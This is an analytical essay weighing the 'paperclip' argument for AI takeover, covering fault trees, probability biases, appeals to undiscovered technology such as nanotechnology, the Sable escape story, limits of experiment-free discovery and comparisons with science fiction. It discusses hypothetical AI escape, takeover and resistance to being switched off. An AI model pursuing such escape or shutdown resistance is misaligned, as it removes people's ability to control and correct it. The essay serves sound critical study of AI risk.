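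Barrett and Baum's tree contains such a premise, since all its routes require that an AI can become superintelligent by improving itself. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes how engineers look for a fault tree's minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of conditions that would bring about the top event. In Barrett and Baum's tree, every minimal cut set includes self-improvement to superintelligence. The tree also has no branches for the physical means by which the machine would defeat people. Barrett and Baum define containment as whatever keeps the AI from gaining a decisive advantage, so if containment fails, the AI gains that advantage by definition. The tree therefore gives no new support for premise 3, that a superintelligence could overcome human resistance. Sotala's menu doesn't require superintelligence, but his routes to a takeover still assume an AI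 that people can't stop in time.

Long lists can also inflate estimates. When Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely Linda was to be a bank teller, the average rating was 3.3 on a nine-point scale. Another group rated the logically equivalent statement that she was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, and the mention of that fitting detail raised the average to 3.9. Sotala's menu yields 324 combinations of details, even without the choice of capability threshold. Someone who gave each combination a cautious-looking probability of 0.1 per cent, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of at least one occurring at about 28 per cent without having learned anything new. The combinations aren't independent, and Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, had already noted that several of his routes could occur together.

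A defender who lists hundreds of routes to the conclusion can make it look certain, and a long list of requirements creates the opposite bias. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver named six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 2 per cent chance. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, treats the forecast as a warning against estimating probabilities this way. Multiplying six probabilities of 50 per cent gives about 1.6 per cent, but surviving one stage is evidence that a candidate will survive the next. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, adds that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the total, and that the conclusion may be true even if some of the premises are false. A critic can therefore make the paperclip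 argument look hopeless by splitting it into twenty requirements.

Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who judge by scenarios favour an outcome reached through a chain of likely steps over an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. Listing the routes to an outcome may therefore correct an estimate that was too low. Their results don't settle which bias is worse here, and the number of routes is weak evidence either way. We have to ask what evidence supports each route and how much the routes overlap.

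### What a defender has to commit to

The critics' most serious worry is that a defender who gives up one refuted detail after another may end up claiming only that a superior mind would find some way, and no discovery in physics or chemistry could count against that. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs a similar charge by the investor Marc Andreessen, that claims that AI will destroy humanity are unfalsifiable speculation rather than science. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which takes the risks seriously, also criticizes most accounts of extinction as vague and lacking a step-by-step path from present systems to catastrophe.

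Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 3 to 12 per cent inflation is more likely to prove right than a forecast of 6 to 9 per cent, but is less informative. They write that a hypothesis has to risk refutation to be valuable, though it loses value if refutation is nearly certain. Dropping details from the paperclip argument similarly makes it more probable but less informative.

To avoid making an empty claim, a defender has to say in advance exactly what outcome the argument predicts and which premises all the routes share. They also have to say how much of their confidence depends on each route, including the "other" branch, and what evidence would rule that route out. The "other" branch needs a fixed share of the probability from the start, particularly if it includes technology nobody can yet describe. Otherwise the defender can move the probability of every failed route into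 it.

Suppose a defender accepts the numbers in the major case and then learns that molecular nanotechnology is impossible. Their estimate has to drop from 0.34 to 0.10. If they keep it at 0.34 because the machine would find another way, they are claiming that P(C|not D) was 0.34 all along, and they should have started at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.34, or about 0.44. If they have discovered a new route in the meantime, they need evidence for it, just as they did for the old one.

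If nanotechnology turned out to be feasible, someone using the same numbers would have to raise their estimate from 0.34 to 0.5. A defender who sees the recent successes in placing carbon atoms on silicon as a reason to worry more must therefore accept that failures in the same laboratories would have been a reason to worry less.

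## Can the argument appeal to technology nobody can yet describe?

Defenders can reasonably expect a superintelligence to find methods that nobody has thought of. But this doesn't show that any of those methods would let it defeat humanity, and it gives no reason to expect that the laws of physics will turn out to be wrong.

### New methods and new physics

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the first superintelligence would probably soon develop every technology we can now foresee, along with many about which we are "as yet clueless". He didn't say whether the unforeseen ones would obey known physics. A defender of the paperclip argument who borrows his remark could mean either that known physics permits many useful methods nobody has found, or that a superintelligence would overturn known physics and do things that now seem physically impossible.

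The claim about undiscovered methods is almost certainly true, because we can know the laws of physics without knowing everything they allow. Proteins, which carry out most functions in living cells, are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid. There are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible chains of only 100 amino acids, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Physicists have known the laws that govern these chains since the 1920s, but evolution and chemists together have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible chains.

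The claim about new physics is much weaker. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists inventions made between 1925 and 2025, including jet aircraft and the atomic bomb. Physicists in 1925 knew the laws that govern a jet engine. The bomb did depend on new physics, because nobody in 1925 knew that neutrons existed or that a uranium nucleus could split. But it didn't break any well-tested rule, and it released no more energy than Einstein's 1905 equation allows. New theories usually preserve the successful predictions of old ones, so engineers can still use Newton's laws to design bridges.

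In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on undiscovered methods rather than new physics. According to *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the book's website, they answer the complaint that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics.

### Brooks on magic

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that nobody can test claims about technology far beyond our own. He imagines bringing Isaac Newton to the present and handing him an iPhone. Newton would see it play films, record sound and do arithmetic, but he wouldn't know how it worked or what it couldn't do. Because prisms work forever, he might expect the phone to work forever without recharging. Since it gives light without fire, he might wonder whether it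 could also turn lead into gold.

Brooks says that once a technology looks like magic to us, we don't know its limits, and nothing could refute what people claim about it. In debates about AI, people often tell him that he doesn't understand how powerful the machines will be. "That is not an argument," he writes. "Nothing in the universe is without limit." His objection applies to premise 3 of the paperclip argument, that a superintelligence could overcome human resistance. If the means are unknown, nobody can check the premise, and a defender could claim in the same way that the machine could switch off the Sun.

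However, we know more physics than Newton, who knew nothing about electricity or the conservation of energy. If a visitor from the future handed us a sealed box, we would know that it needed a source of energy, gave off heat and couldn't send a signal faster than light. Brooks's objection therefore works against a machine that might do anything, but not against one that finds new methods within known physics. Known physics still allows many ways to kill people, so we can't use its limits to decide whether premise 3 is true.

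Nintil's blog essay *Set Sail For Fail?* argues more specifically that researchers have written a great deal about why an AI might have dangerous goals, but little about how it would win. When they do describe how, they often rely on nanotechnology, an AI that repeatedly improves itself, or manipulation that could convince anyone of anything. Nintil suspects that each of these may run into physical limits that deserve more thought. One example is a superintelligence that discovers a pattern of buzzes and hums that makes anyone who hears it obey, though nobody has shown that such a sound exists.

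Nintil traces the lack of detail to what Yudkowsky calls Vingean uncertainty, which means being confident that a very intelligent agent will reach its goal but not knowing how it will do so. In a stronger version, we can't conceive of what the agent would do, so there is little point in studying its options. Nintil rejects the stronger version because we roughly know the laws of physics, and large, unexpected regularities that someone could exploit are very unlikely to exist. The early steps are also fairly predictable. The machine would hack, bribe and impersonate people over the internet, and later it would need humans or robots to act for it.

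A superintelligence's power would also depend on its surroundings. One running in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and one in 17th-century London might not do much better. Nintil still takes the risk of extinction seriously, and argues that writers should argue for that risk without relying on exotic technology.

### Nanotechnology as a minimum estimate

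In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky answers demands for detail by describing one plan, which he calls a "lower-bound model". The plan, which titotal examined, starts with proteins ordered from a laboratory and leads to diamondoid bacteria that spread around the world on the jet stream, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky argues that if this plan would work, a superintelligence would use it or something better, but he isn't predicting that this scenario will happen.

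This reasoning is valid as far as it goes. Let *v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₙ be the machine's chances of success with each plan we know about, and let *u* be its chance with the best plan we don't know about. If it can tell which plan is best, its chance of success is

max(*v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₙ, *u*) ≥ max(*v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₙ).

The inequality holds however little we know about *u*, so a defender doesn't have to describe the unknown technology. But the minimum is only as high as the best known plan makes it. If titotal is right about the chemistry of diamond, Yudkowsky's plan adds nothing to the minimum, which has to come from another plan, such as one that uses an engineered microbe.

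The inequality also assumes that people's defences stay the same. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that a deep understanding of nature always has both helpful and harmful uses. He worries that there may be an easy recipe for ending humanity that we are not clever enough to find. He also warns that pessimists easily mistake not knowing a solution for there being none, as many people did in the 1970s when they expected a population explosion to end in disaster. Anyone who counts undiscovered weapons should therefore also count undiscovered defences.

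Yudkowsky adds that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized computers. He has heard this less often since AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The critics had mistaken a difficult problem for a nearly impossible one. But AlphaFold 2 learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over about half a century. Predicting the shape of a natural protein is also much easier than designing new proteins that assemble themselves into a factory.

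In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the living cell as a safer minimum for what future technology could do. Algae are self-copying factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. Their ribosomes build proteins by following genetic instructions. Engineers might do better, because evolution can't start a design again from scratch. For example, a nerve that controls a giraffe's larynx runs from the brain down the neck, loops around the aorta and climbs back up, a route of about fifteen feet. The giraffe inherited this layout from its fish ancestors, in which the route was direct.

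Algae prove that self-copying solar factories are possible, but not that anyone could build one that makes weapons on command, let alone quickly. The best historical example that Yudkowsky and Soares give shows the difference. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated how small a library could be. He took the text of all the books ever written to be about 10¹⁵ bits and allowed 100 atoms per bit, which he knew was enough because DNA needs only about 50. That makes 10¹⁷ atoms, which would fit in a cube about a tenth of a millimetre wide.

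Feynman foresaw the benefits of miniaturization long before most people did. But by Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, the storage element of a modern memory card still holds only about 1/6,000 as many bits in the same volume as he envisioned. They concede that showing something is physically possible doesn't prove that engineers will manage it.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls this kind of reasoning exploratory engineering. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out what a rocket would need to reach space, 41 years before one did. A rocket with exhaust speed *u* that burns its fuel until its mass has fallen from *m*₀ to *m*₁ gains a speed of

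*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁).

Escaping the Earth takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres a second, ignoring air resistance and other losses. A rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust leaves at about 4.4 kilometres a second, has to start at 13 times its final mass. A rocket burning gunpowder, whose exhaust leaves at about 1 kilometre a second, would have to start at more than 70,000 times its final mass. Tsiolkovsky could therefore say which fuels would work before anyone had built the engines.

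Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples, and complains that almost nobody does similar work on the technologies a superintelligence might build. It suggests that researchers pick one technology, specify the number and ability of the AIs, and estimate how long they would need. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too, even though nobody can predict how. If the expert-level AIs would fail, defenders of the argument would have to say what extra ability would let smarter ones succeed. This method would meet Brooks's demand for limits, because critics could check each assumption and each step.

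### Losing at chess

A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can predict that she will lose without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) similarly point out in *The ethics of artificial intelligence* that the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had to give up predicting its individual moves to build a machine that played better than any human. Defenders of the paperclip argument say we can likewise predict that a superintelligence would defeat us without knowing what technology it would use.

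Chess players can even calculate how badly they will do. Under the Elo rating system, a player with rating *R*₁ who meets an opponent with rating *R*₂ can expect an average score per game of

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A beginner rated 1,000 against a grandmaster rated 2,800 should score about one point in 32,000 games. This is an exact, testable forecast that says nothing about the moves, so a prediction doesn't become empty just because it leaves out the method.

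However, the forecast relies on a long record of games. Both ratings come from results against other players, who were rated the same way. No superintelligence has competed against humanity, or against anything else that would give it a rating, so we have much less reason to be confident in a similar forecast about one.

Chess also has fixed rules that both players know. A grandmaster can surprise a beginner with a clever move, but can't add a second queen on the first turn. Outside chess, nobody has a complete list of the possible moves. Defenders can reply that this makes our position worse, since the machine might find moves we didn't know existed. That is true, but it doesn't guarantee that any of those moves would win.

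In some games and positions, extra skill makes no difference. In chess, a player with a king and queen against a lone king can always force checkmate within ten moves if it is their turn, so the best player in the world would lose that position to a competent amateur. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can't beat a child who has learned the right replies. Superior intelligence wins only if the game is complicated enough for it to matter and the starting position isn't already lost.

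Politics, war and technology are complicated enough to reward intelligence, but the starting position is harder to judge. A machine on a few rented servers would have very few pieces, while people would have the power stations, factories and armies. It might start with many more if companies and governments had already put it in charge of some of these, as in Sotala's gradual takeover. If the position is winnable, the chess comparison makes it reasonable to expect a winning move we can't foresee. But the comparison gives no evidence for Premise 3, which is that the position is winnable.

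### The story of Sable

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Sable, an AI that a company called Galvanic has trained to reason. Galvanic gives it a large set of math problems to solve. Sable escapes, and the events that follow include a pandemic in several waves. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a guide to a video version of the story, notes that the book gives Sable abilities that today's most powerful models lack but might have within a few years, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words. In the last chapter of the story, a superintelligence has artificial ribosomes, uses the oceans as a coolant until they boil, and takes stars apart for their hydrogen.

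In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the story isn't a prediction, and that the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it. They write in *Why did you pick this setup?* that every detail of such a story is another chance for it to be wrong, and that the case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. They expect the real future to be so strange that readers would not believe an accurate account, which makes their own version "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They also chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events, as they explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*

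They are more committed to the ending. According to *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, it is their best guess at what is physically possible. They expect a superintelligence to come close to the physical limits of technology, though they can't say by what means. But they add that how close it comes doesn't matter, so showing that the oceans would never boil would not refute them.

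These disclaimers mean the story can't also serve as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares made it sound plausible on purpose, so a reader who finds it plausible has learned little about the future. They think ten or a hundred stories with the same ending would be more convincing, but they had no room for them. Even a hundred stories by the same two writers would probably share the same assumptions about what a superintelligence can do. Yudkowsky and Soares also invite doubters to write a detailed story that ends well, and say such stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to control or unrealistically powerless. But a doubter who disputes premise 3 thinks a less powerful AI is realistic.

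In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their review of the book for Mechanize, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu say they expected evidence but found vague theoretical arguments illustrated with parables and analogies. They also point out that one of the book's three parts is fiction. The three reviewers founded Mechanize, which aims to automate work with AI, so they have an interest in the question. Their complaint is fair against anyone who offers Sable as proof, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't, so the reviewers also have to show that the arguments in the first part fail.

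The reviewer for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, praised the book's prose but thought it left three questions open: how hard it is to give an AI safe goals, whether an AI with bad goals would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. The appeal to unknown technology is supposed to answer the second question. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for Asterisk magazine, insisted that "details matter". *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her, agrees on that point but calls her review disappointing.

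### Can thought replace experiment?

Even if known physics permits a decisive weapon, an AI has to discover how to build it. *Contra EY*, written a week after *AGI Ruin*, asks whether an AI could destroy us without trial and error. If the AI has to run many physical experiments, it may need laboratories, suppliers and months of work, and people would have time to notice.

Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They agree that minds a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. If a fraction *p* of a project consists of thinking, and the machine thinks *s* times as fast as people do, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

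1/[(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

Suppose a ten-year project takes nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for results. A machine that thinks 10,000 times as fast would finish the thinking in about eight hours but would still have to wait the year, so the project would go only about ten times as fast.

They reply that a clever researcher can also shorten the wait by reanalysing old data, finding quicker tests, running many tests at once, or building a device that works whichever of the researcher's ten best guesses is right. They cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule after better methods let researchers map most of the genome in the project's last two years. The late acceleration supports their point, but the project still took about 13 years, so it is weak evidence that waiting time can shrink by a factor of thousands.

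Their other example is Einstein. Astronomers tested general relativity on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, by measuring how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait for this, because the theory already explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. They say that the test took eight years. Einstein completed the theory only in November 1915, but he had published an earlier prediction about starlight in 1911. For light that just grazes the Sun, general relativity gives an angle of

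4*GM*/(*c*²*R*) ≈ 1.75 arcseconds,

where *M* and *R* are the Sun's mass and radius. The 1911 prediction was about half as large. Einstein corrected it by thinking, before anyone had measured the effect, which is impressive support for the reply. But the episode also shows that the best physicist of his time could reason his way to a wrong number, and the data on Mercury came from generations of astronomers at their telescopes.

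*AGI Ruin* makes the more ambitious claim that minds much smarter than ours could learn from far less evidence. In theory, each bit of new information can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so *n* bits can single out one hypothesis among 2ⁿ. A few frames of video contain millions of bits. In Yudkowsky's best-known example, a superintelligence watching a falling apple would already be considering general relativity by the third frame. A reader who quotes this example in a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI objects that people who repeat it don't understand the arguments for general relativity.

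The machine could not learn from the video of a falling apple whether Newton's theory or Einstein's was right. Near the Earth's surface, the two theories' predictions for the apple differ by roughly *GM*/(*c*²*R*), now with the Earth's mass and radius, or less than one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, that is about a nanometre, which no ordinary camera could record. The machine might still think of general relativity, which is all that Yudkowsky claims here. But bits of information help it choose between hypotheses only if the hypotheses predict different bits. A machine that has thought of a thousand possible nanomachines has the same problem if existing data don't show which of them would work.

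### AI discoveries in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If most of them hold up, the model has found hundreds of results that people had missed, using rules that mathematicians already knew. That would make it easier to believe that known physics also has many undiscovered uses.

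Checking of the results has only begun. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers for years?*). A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*). The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted have not endorsed the findings (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

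About 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This check catches errors such as a wrong sign, and it needs no laboratory. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that it doesn't establish that a result is new or important.

This makes mathematics the most favourable case for discovery by thought alone. In the formula for research speed, *p* is close to 1 for mathematics, so faster thinking speeds up almost the whole project. A chemist who designs a molecule can simulate it, but still has to make it to find out whether the simulation was right. The manuscripts are therefore good evidence about how well machines can reason, but much weaker evidence about how quickly they could invent a physical weapon.

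A discovery in biology would be closer to the question, but its value as evidence would depend on what data the model was given. Suppose a model helped to discover a new enzyme after a laboratory had given it years of unpublished results. Its contribution might be important, but experimenters would already have done the slow part. A better test of Yudkowsky's scenario would be whether a machine could design a new kind of molecular device from published data alone and get it right on the first attempt.

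## Does resemblance to science fiction count against the argument?

Resemblance to science fiction can be a reason to distrust the paperclip argument before examining it, but it can't show that the conclusion is false.

Critics who compare the argument to science fiction often combine three complaints: the idea came from fiction, people believe it because it makes a good story, and it serves the interests of those who tell it. If novelists invented the idea, nobody had to observe anything to think of it. If people believe it because it is exciting, its popularity is weak evidence that it is true. If people gain money or influence by telling it, we should give their word less weight. But these complaints are about people, while the argument is about what a machine would do, so a critic who proved all three would still have to say which premise is false.

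### Ideas that began in fiction

In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski calls the computer that takes over the world "a staple scifi trope". The plot is old. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots kill every human but one. Čapek's robots rebel against their masters, whereas the paperclip machine has no grievance. Futurists and philosophers came up with the paperclip example, but fiction may have influenced them. Grba (2025) points out in *Insidious Imaginaries* that writers such as Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke have inspired several generations of scientists and engineers.

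Suppose that the idea did come from fiction. In Jules Verne's novel *From the Earth to the Moon* (1865), a cannon about 270 metres long fires three men into space. To leave the barrel at 11 kilometres a second, they would need an average acceleration of

*v*²/2*L* = (11,000)²/(2 × 270) ≈ 220,000 m/s²,

which is more than 20,000 times the acceleration due to gravity and would crush them. Tsiolkovsky, who said that Verne had first interested him in space travel, gave up the cannon and worked out what a rocket would need. Astronauts flew around the Moon in 1968. The idea came from a novel and the novel's machine was impossible, but people could still get to the Moon.

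Grba explains that science fiction usually starts from an invention that readers can imagine within the story, and that the writer doesn't have to show that anyone could build it. Grba concludes that such stories can supply metaphors for thought experiments but not valid forecasts. Defenders of the paperclip argument can agree, since none of its premises refers to a story.

Grba also objects to Bostrom's argument itself, seeing no reason why software with a predefined goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. But Bostrom claims that the machine would seek control as a means to some other goal, such as making paperclips, so this objection doesn't address premise 2.

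### Believing a good story

Cegłowski's talk includes a parody in which a team builds a robot that tells jokes and lets it help improve its own design. Over a weekend the robot improves itself again and again, and on Monday its first joke is so funny that the researchers die laughing. Soon everyone else dies the same way, and the robot builds spaceships to look for other species to amuse. Cegłowski says he tells the story to "vaccinate" his audience against Bostrom's argument.

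The parody's silly goal doesn't weaken the argument, since making paperclips is a silly goal too. The parody works better as a criticism of premise 3, that a superintelligence could overcome human resistance, because it gives the robot a fatal joke although nobody has shown that one exists. More serious versions of the argument are open to the same criticism if they give the machine a weapon without explaining how it works.

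Cegłowski worries mainly about how persuasive such stories are. He used to drive home at night listening to a radio show about conspiracies, and end up convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He asks us to imagine visitors in funny robes who make an irrefutable case that a UFO will land in two years. We could judge their arguments, which he calls the inside view, or take the outside view and conclude from their robes, their remote compound and their habit of speaking in unison that they are a cult.

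The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Soares leads, published a point-by-point reply. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) accepts that looking like a crank is some evidence against a person's claims, but holds that it matters much less once we have heard the arguments. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but someone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason, without looking at the engineering, would have lost.

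This disagreement is easier to see in a formula. If C is the conclusion and someone finds the arguments for it convincing, the odds of C should change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(convinced | C true) / P(convinced | C false).

Suppose two readers each start by giving C a 10 per cent probability, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being convinced if C is true. A careful reader who would be convinced only 10 per cent of the time if C were false should move to 50 per cent after being convinced. A gullible reader who would be convinced 80 per cent of the time if C were false should move only to about 11 per cent.

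MIRI says that a useful argument is one that is more likely to work if its conclusion is true, which means the ratio should be well above 1. Cegłowski says that for him it is close to 1. Both can be right, because the ratio depends on the reader as well as the argument. Readers can get some idea of their own ratio. Cegłowski describes how Scott Alexander, when he was young, read alternative histories by various cranks and found each of them convincing. Since the histories contradicted one another, he concluded that he couldn't trust his judgement on that subject.

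Calling a story fiction may not weaken its effect. In 2000 Melanie Green and Timothy Brock reported experiments in which students read about a psychiatric patient who murders a girl in a shopping mall. Students who were more absorbed in the story agreed more with beliefs that fitted it, and it made little difference whether the researchers presented it as fact or fiction. The experiments weren't about AI, but they suggest that Yudkowsky and Soares can't stop the takeover story in their 2025 book from influencing readers just by saying that it isn't a prediction. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasting experiments suggest that vivid details can add to the effect.

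Academic writing on the subject has similar faults. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases for articles on AI and existential risk. They narrowed the 233 records they found to 81 peer-reviewed papers, and at least two of them read each paper. They report finding many bold claims with little support, and many descriptions of AI as if it were human. One paper supposes that an AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Another divides history into the periods before and after machines become conscious.

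Those papers do sound like science fiction, but the paperclip argument doesn't need a machine that is conscious or fears death. A machine whose only goal is more paperclips would resist being switched off even if it were not conscious and had no fear of death. The review also left out blogs and books, where defenders have published most of the paperclip argument, so its findings are better evidence about the academic literature than about the argument itself.

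Bareis and colleagues also cite the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's warning about "if and then" scenarios. A writer begins with "if a machine became superintelligent" and a few pages later discusses what to do about it, as though the machine were no longer hypothetical. This mistake is easy to make with the paperclip argument, because its conclusion leaves open whether anyone will build the machine.

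### Who benefits from the story?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks that technology executives who tell such stories are describing themselves. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) says that Silicon Valley has unconsciously created "a devil in their own image". He discusses Elon Musk's version of the paperclip story, in which an AI that picks strawberries destroys civilization and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang points out that technology companies already pursue growth with the same single-mindedness and try to destroy their competitors.

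Chiang thinks the fears are probably genuine. If the warnings were a ploy to distract people from what the companies were doing, he would expect Mark Zuckerberg to issue the loudest ones, but Zuckerberg was fairly complacent about AI. Chiang thinks the fears reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue.

Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that an analogy can't settle whether a danger is real. Nobody would argue that fusion power stations are impossible because stars already work that way. He also showed how easy it is to find such resemblances. One could say that physicists imagined black holes, which pull in everything around them, in their own image, because famous physicists such as Einstein attract money that might have gone to the humanities, but black holes still exist.

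Several of Chiang's readers objected that he was writing about the dangers of capitalism and only using AI to illustrate them. That is mostly fair, but Chiang does make one argument about AI itself. He thinks a machine clever enough to solve problems no human can ought to be able to consider whether covering the planet in strawberries is a good idea. Most adults can do this, and he calls the ability insight.

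His own comparison weakens that argument. He says that the people who run corporations presumably have insight, but that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. Alexander similarly says that Facebook's employees all know people value offline friendships, but the company has little reason to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence could likewise understand that people don't want strawberry fields everywhere and still have no reason to stop planting them.

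Corporations give premise 2 some support, since companies with very different products all seek money and market share. They are much weaker evidence for premise 3, because a company needs workers and customers, who can leave, and governments can regulate it or break it up. A superintelligence might not need workers or customers.

The science journalist Adam Becker, who has a PhD in cosmology, makes a harsher charge in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). In Hendrix's *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (2025), an interview about the book, he says technology billionaires have adopted a philosophy that lets them believe what is good for their businesses is good for humanity. He considers them true believers in this philosophy, and traces much of it to eugenics and Christian beliefs about the end of the world, "filtered through bad readings of science fiction".

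In the interview, Becker mainly criticizes the promise that AI will solve climate change and take humanity to an interstellar paradise. His physical argument, like Tom Murphy's calculation about waste heat, is that energy use can't keep growing at a steady rate. At 3 per cent a year, he says, people would need the Sun's entire output after about 1,200 years. Becker is right that such growth has to end, but a machine would be dangerous long before it used that much energy.

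If someone would make a claim whether or not it was true, hearing them make it is not evidence for or against it. In the formula above, the ratio is 1, so we are left with our other evidence. We should therefore ignore a billionaire's word on how powerful AI will become, not believe the opposite. MIRI similarly argues that nobody should decide how much to spend on nuclear safety based on whether they like the temperament of Leo Szilard, who helped to discover how a nuclear chain reaction could work.

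The people in this debate also have conflicting interests. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) notes that Becker's book begins with Yudkowsky, who has hoped for perfect health and immortality. But Yudkowsky now argues that nobody should build a superintelligence, and stopping that work would be bad for the companies trying to build one. He and Soares also have an interest in their position, because a nonprofit that warns of a danger can raise money to prevent it. The founders of Mechanize, who reviewed their book, have a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. If interests alone could refute a claim, we would have to reject the claims of both sides.

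### Can stories count as evidence?

In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky objected to treating stories as evidence. When he brought up advanced AI, people often asked whether he meant something like the *Terminator* or *Matrix* films. He argued that an author chooses what happens in a story, so a film about robots isn't a record of anything robots did. A film can mislead even as a starting point, because people tend to adjust their expectations too little from it. A story also follows one course of events, while a forecaster has to divide the probability among many.

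By the same reasoning, stories are not evidence against the argument. The existence of *The Terminator* is no more evidence that machines will be harmless than that they will be dangerous.

Both sides have broken this rule. Cegłowski doubts that an intelligent machine would have a goal as simple as making paperclips, and illustrates his doubt with a robot from the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that despairs when it learns its purpose is to pass the butter. The writers made the robot despair for comic effect, so its reaction isn't evidence of how a real machine would behave. Near the end of one version of the talk on Idle Words, he calls for "better scifi" and recommends Stanisław Lem and the Strugatsky brothers, whose work he finds humbler about technology. Better novels might improve people's sense of what could go wrong, but they wouldn't be evidence either.

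MIRI also uses fiction in its reply to Cegłowski, who had cited Australia's failed attempt to massacre emus with machine guns in the 1930s as an example of cleverer creatures losing to less clever ones. MIRI says that science fiction gives both sides a chance in wars between humans and machines because that makes better drama, and that a cartoon from the webcomic *xkcd* does a better job. The cartoon is no better evidence than science fiction films are. MIRI's real evidence is that people once fought rats with clubs and cats and now use traps, poison and birth control. The emus are also real evidence, but only one case.

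The reply also quotes Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation*, in which a character predicts that two rival military computers will keep demanding to be made bigger until humans are pawns in their game. MIRI says only that the passage proves Lem was thinking about such things, not that he would have agreed with MIRI. This use is legitimate because a novel is good evidence of what its author had thought of.

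Cegłowski quotes a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that is harder to classify, in which tiny factories hidden all over the world suddenly produce nerve gas or "target-seeking mosquito-like missiles". The passage is harmless as an illustration of how quickly people might lose. But if a reader accepts premise 3 because the attack is so easy to picture, the passage has become fictional evidence, even though it appears in a work of philosophy.

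### When resemblance is evidence

The formula used for convincing arguments also applies to resemblance to science fiction. The resemblance makes a prediction less probable only if it is more common among false predictions than among true ones. If it is twice as common, a reader who started at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to odds of 1 to 8, or about 11 per cent. Calling the argument a trope, a religion and a comic book doesn't justify three adjustments if all three labels describe the same resemblance.

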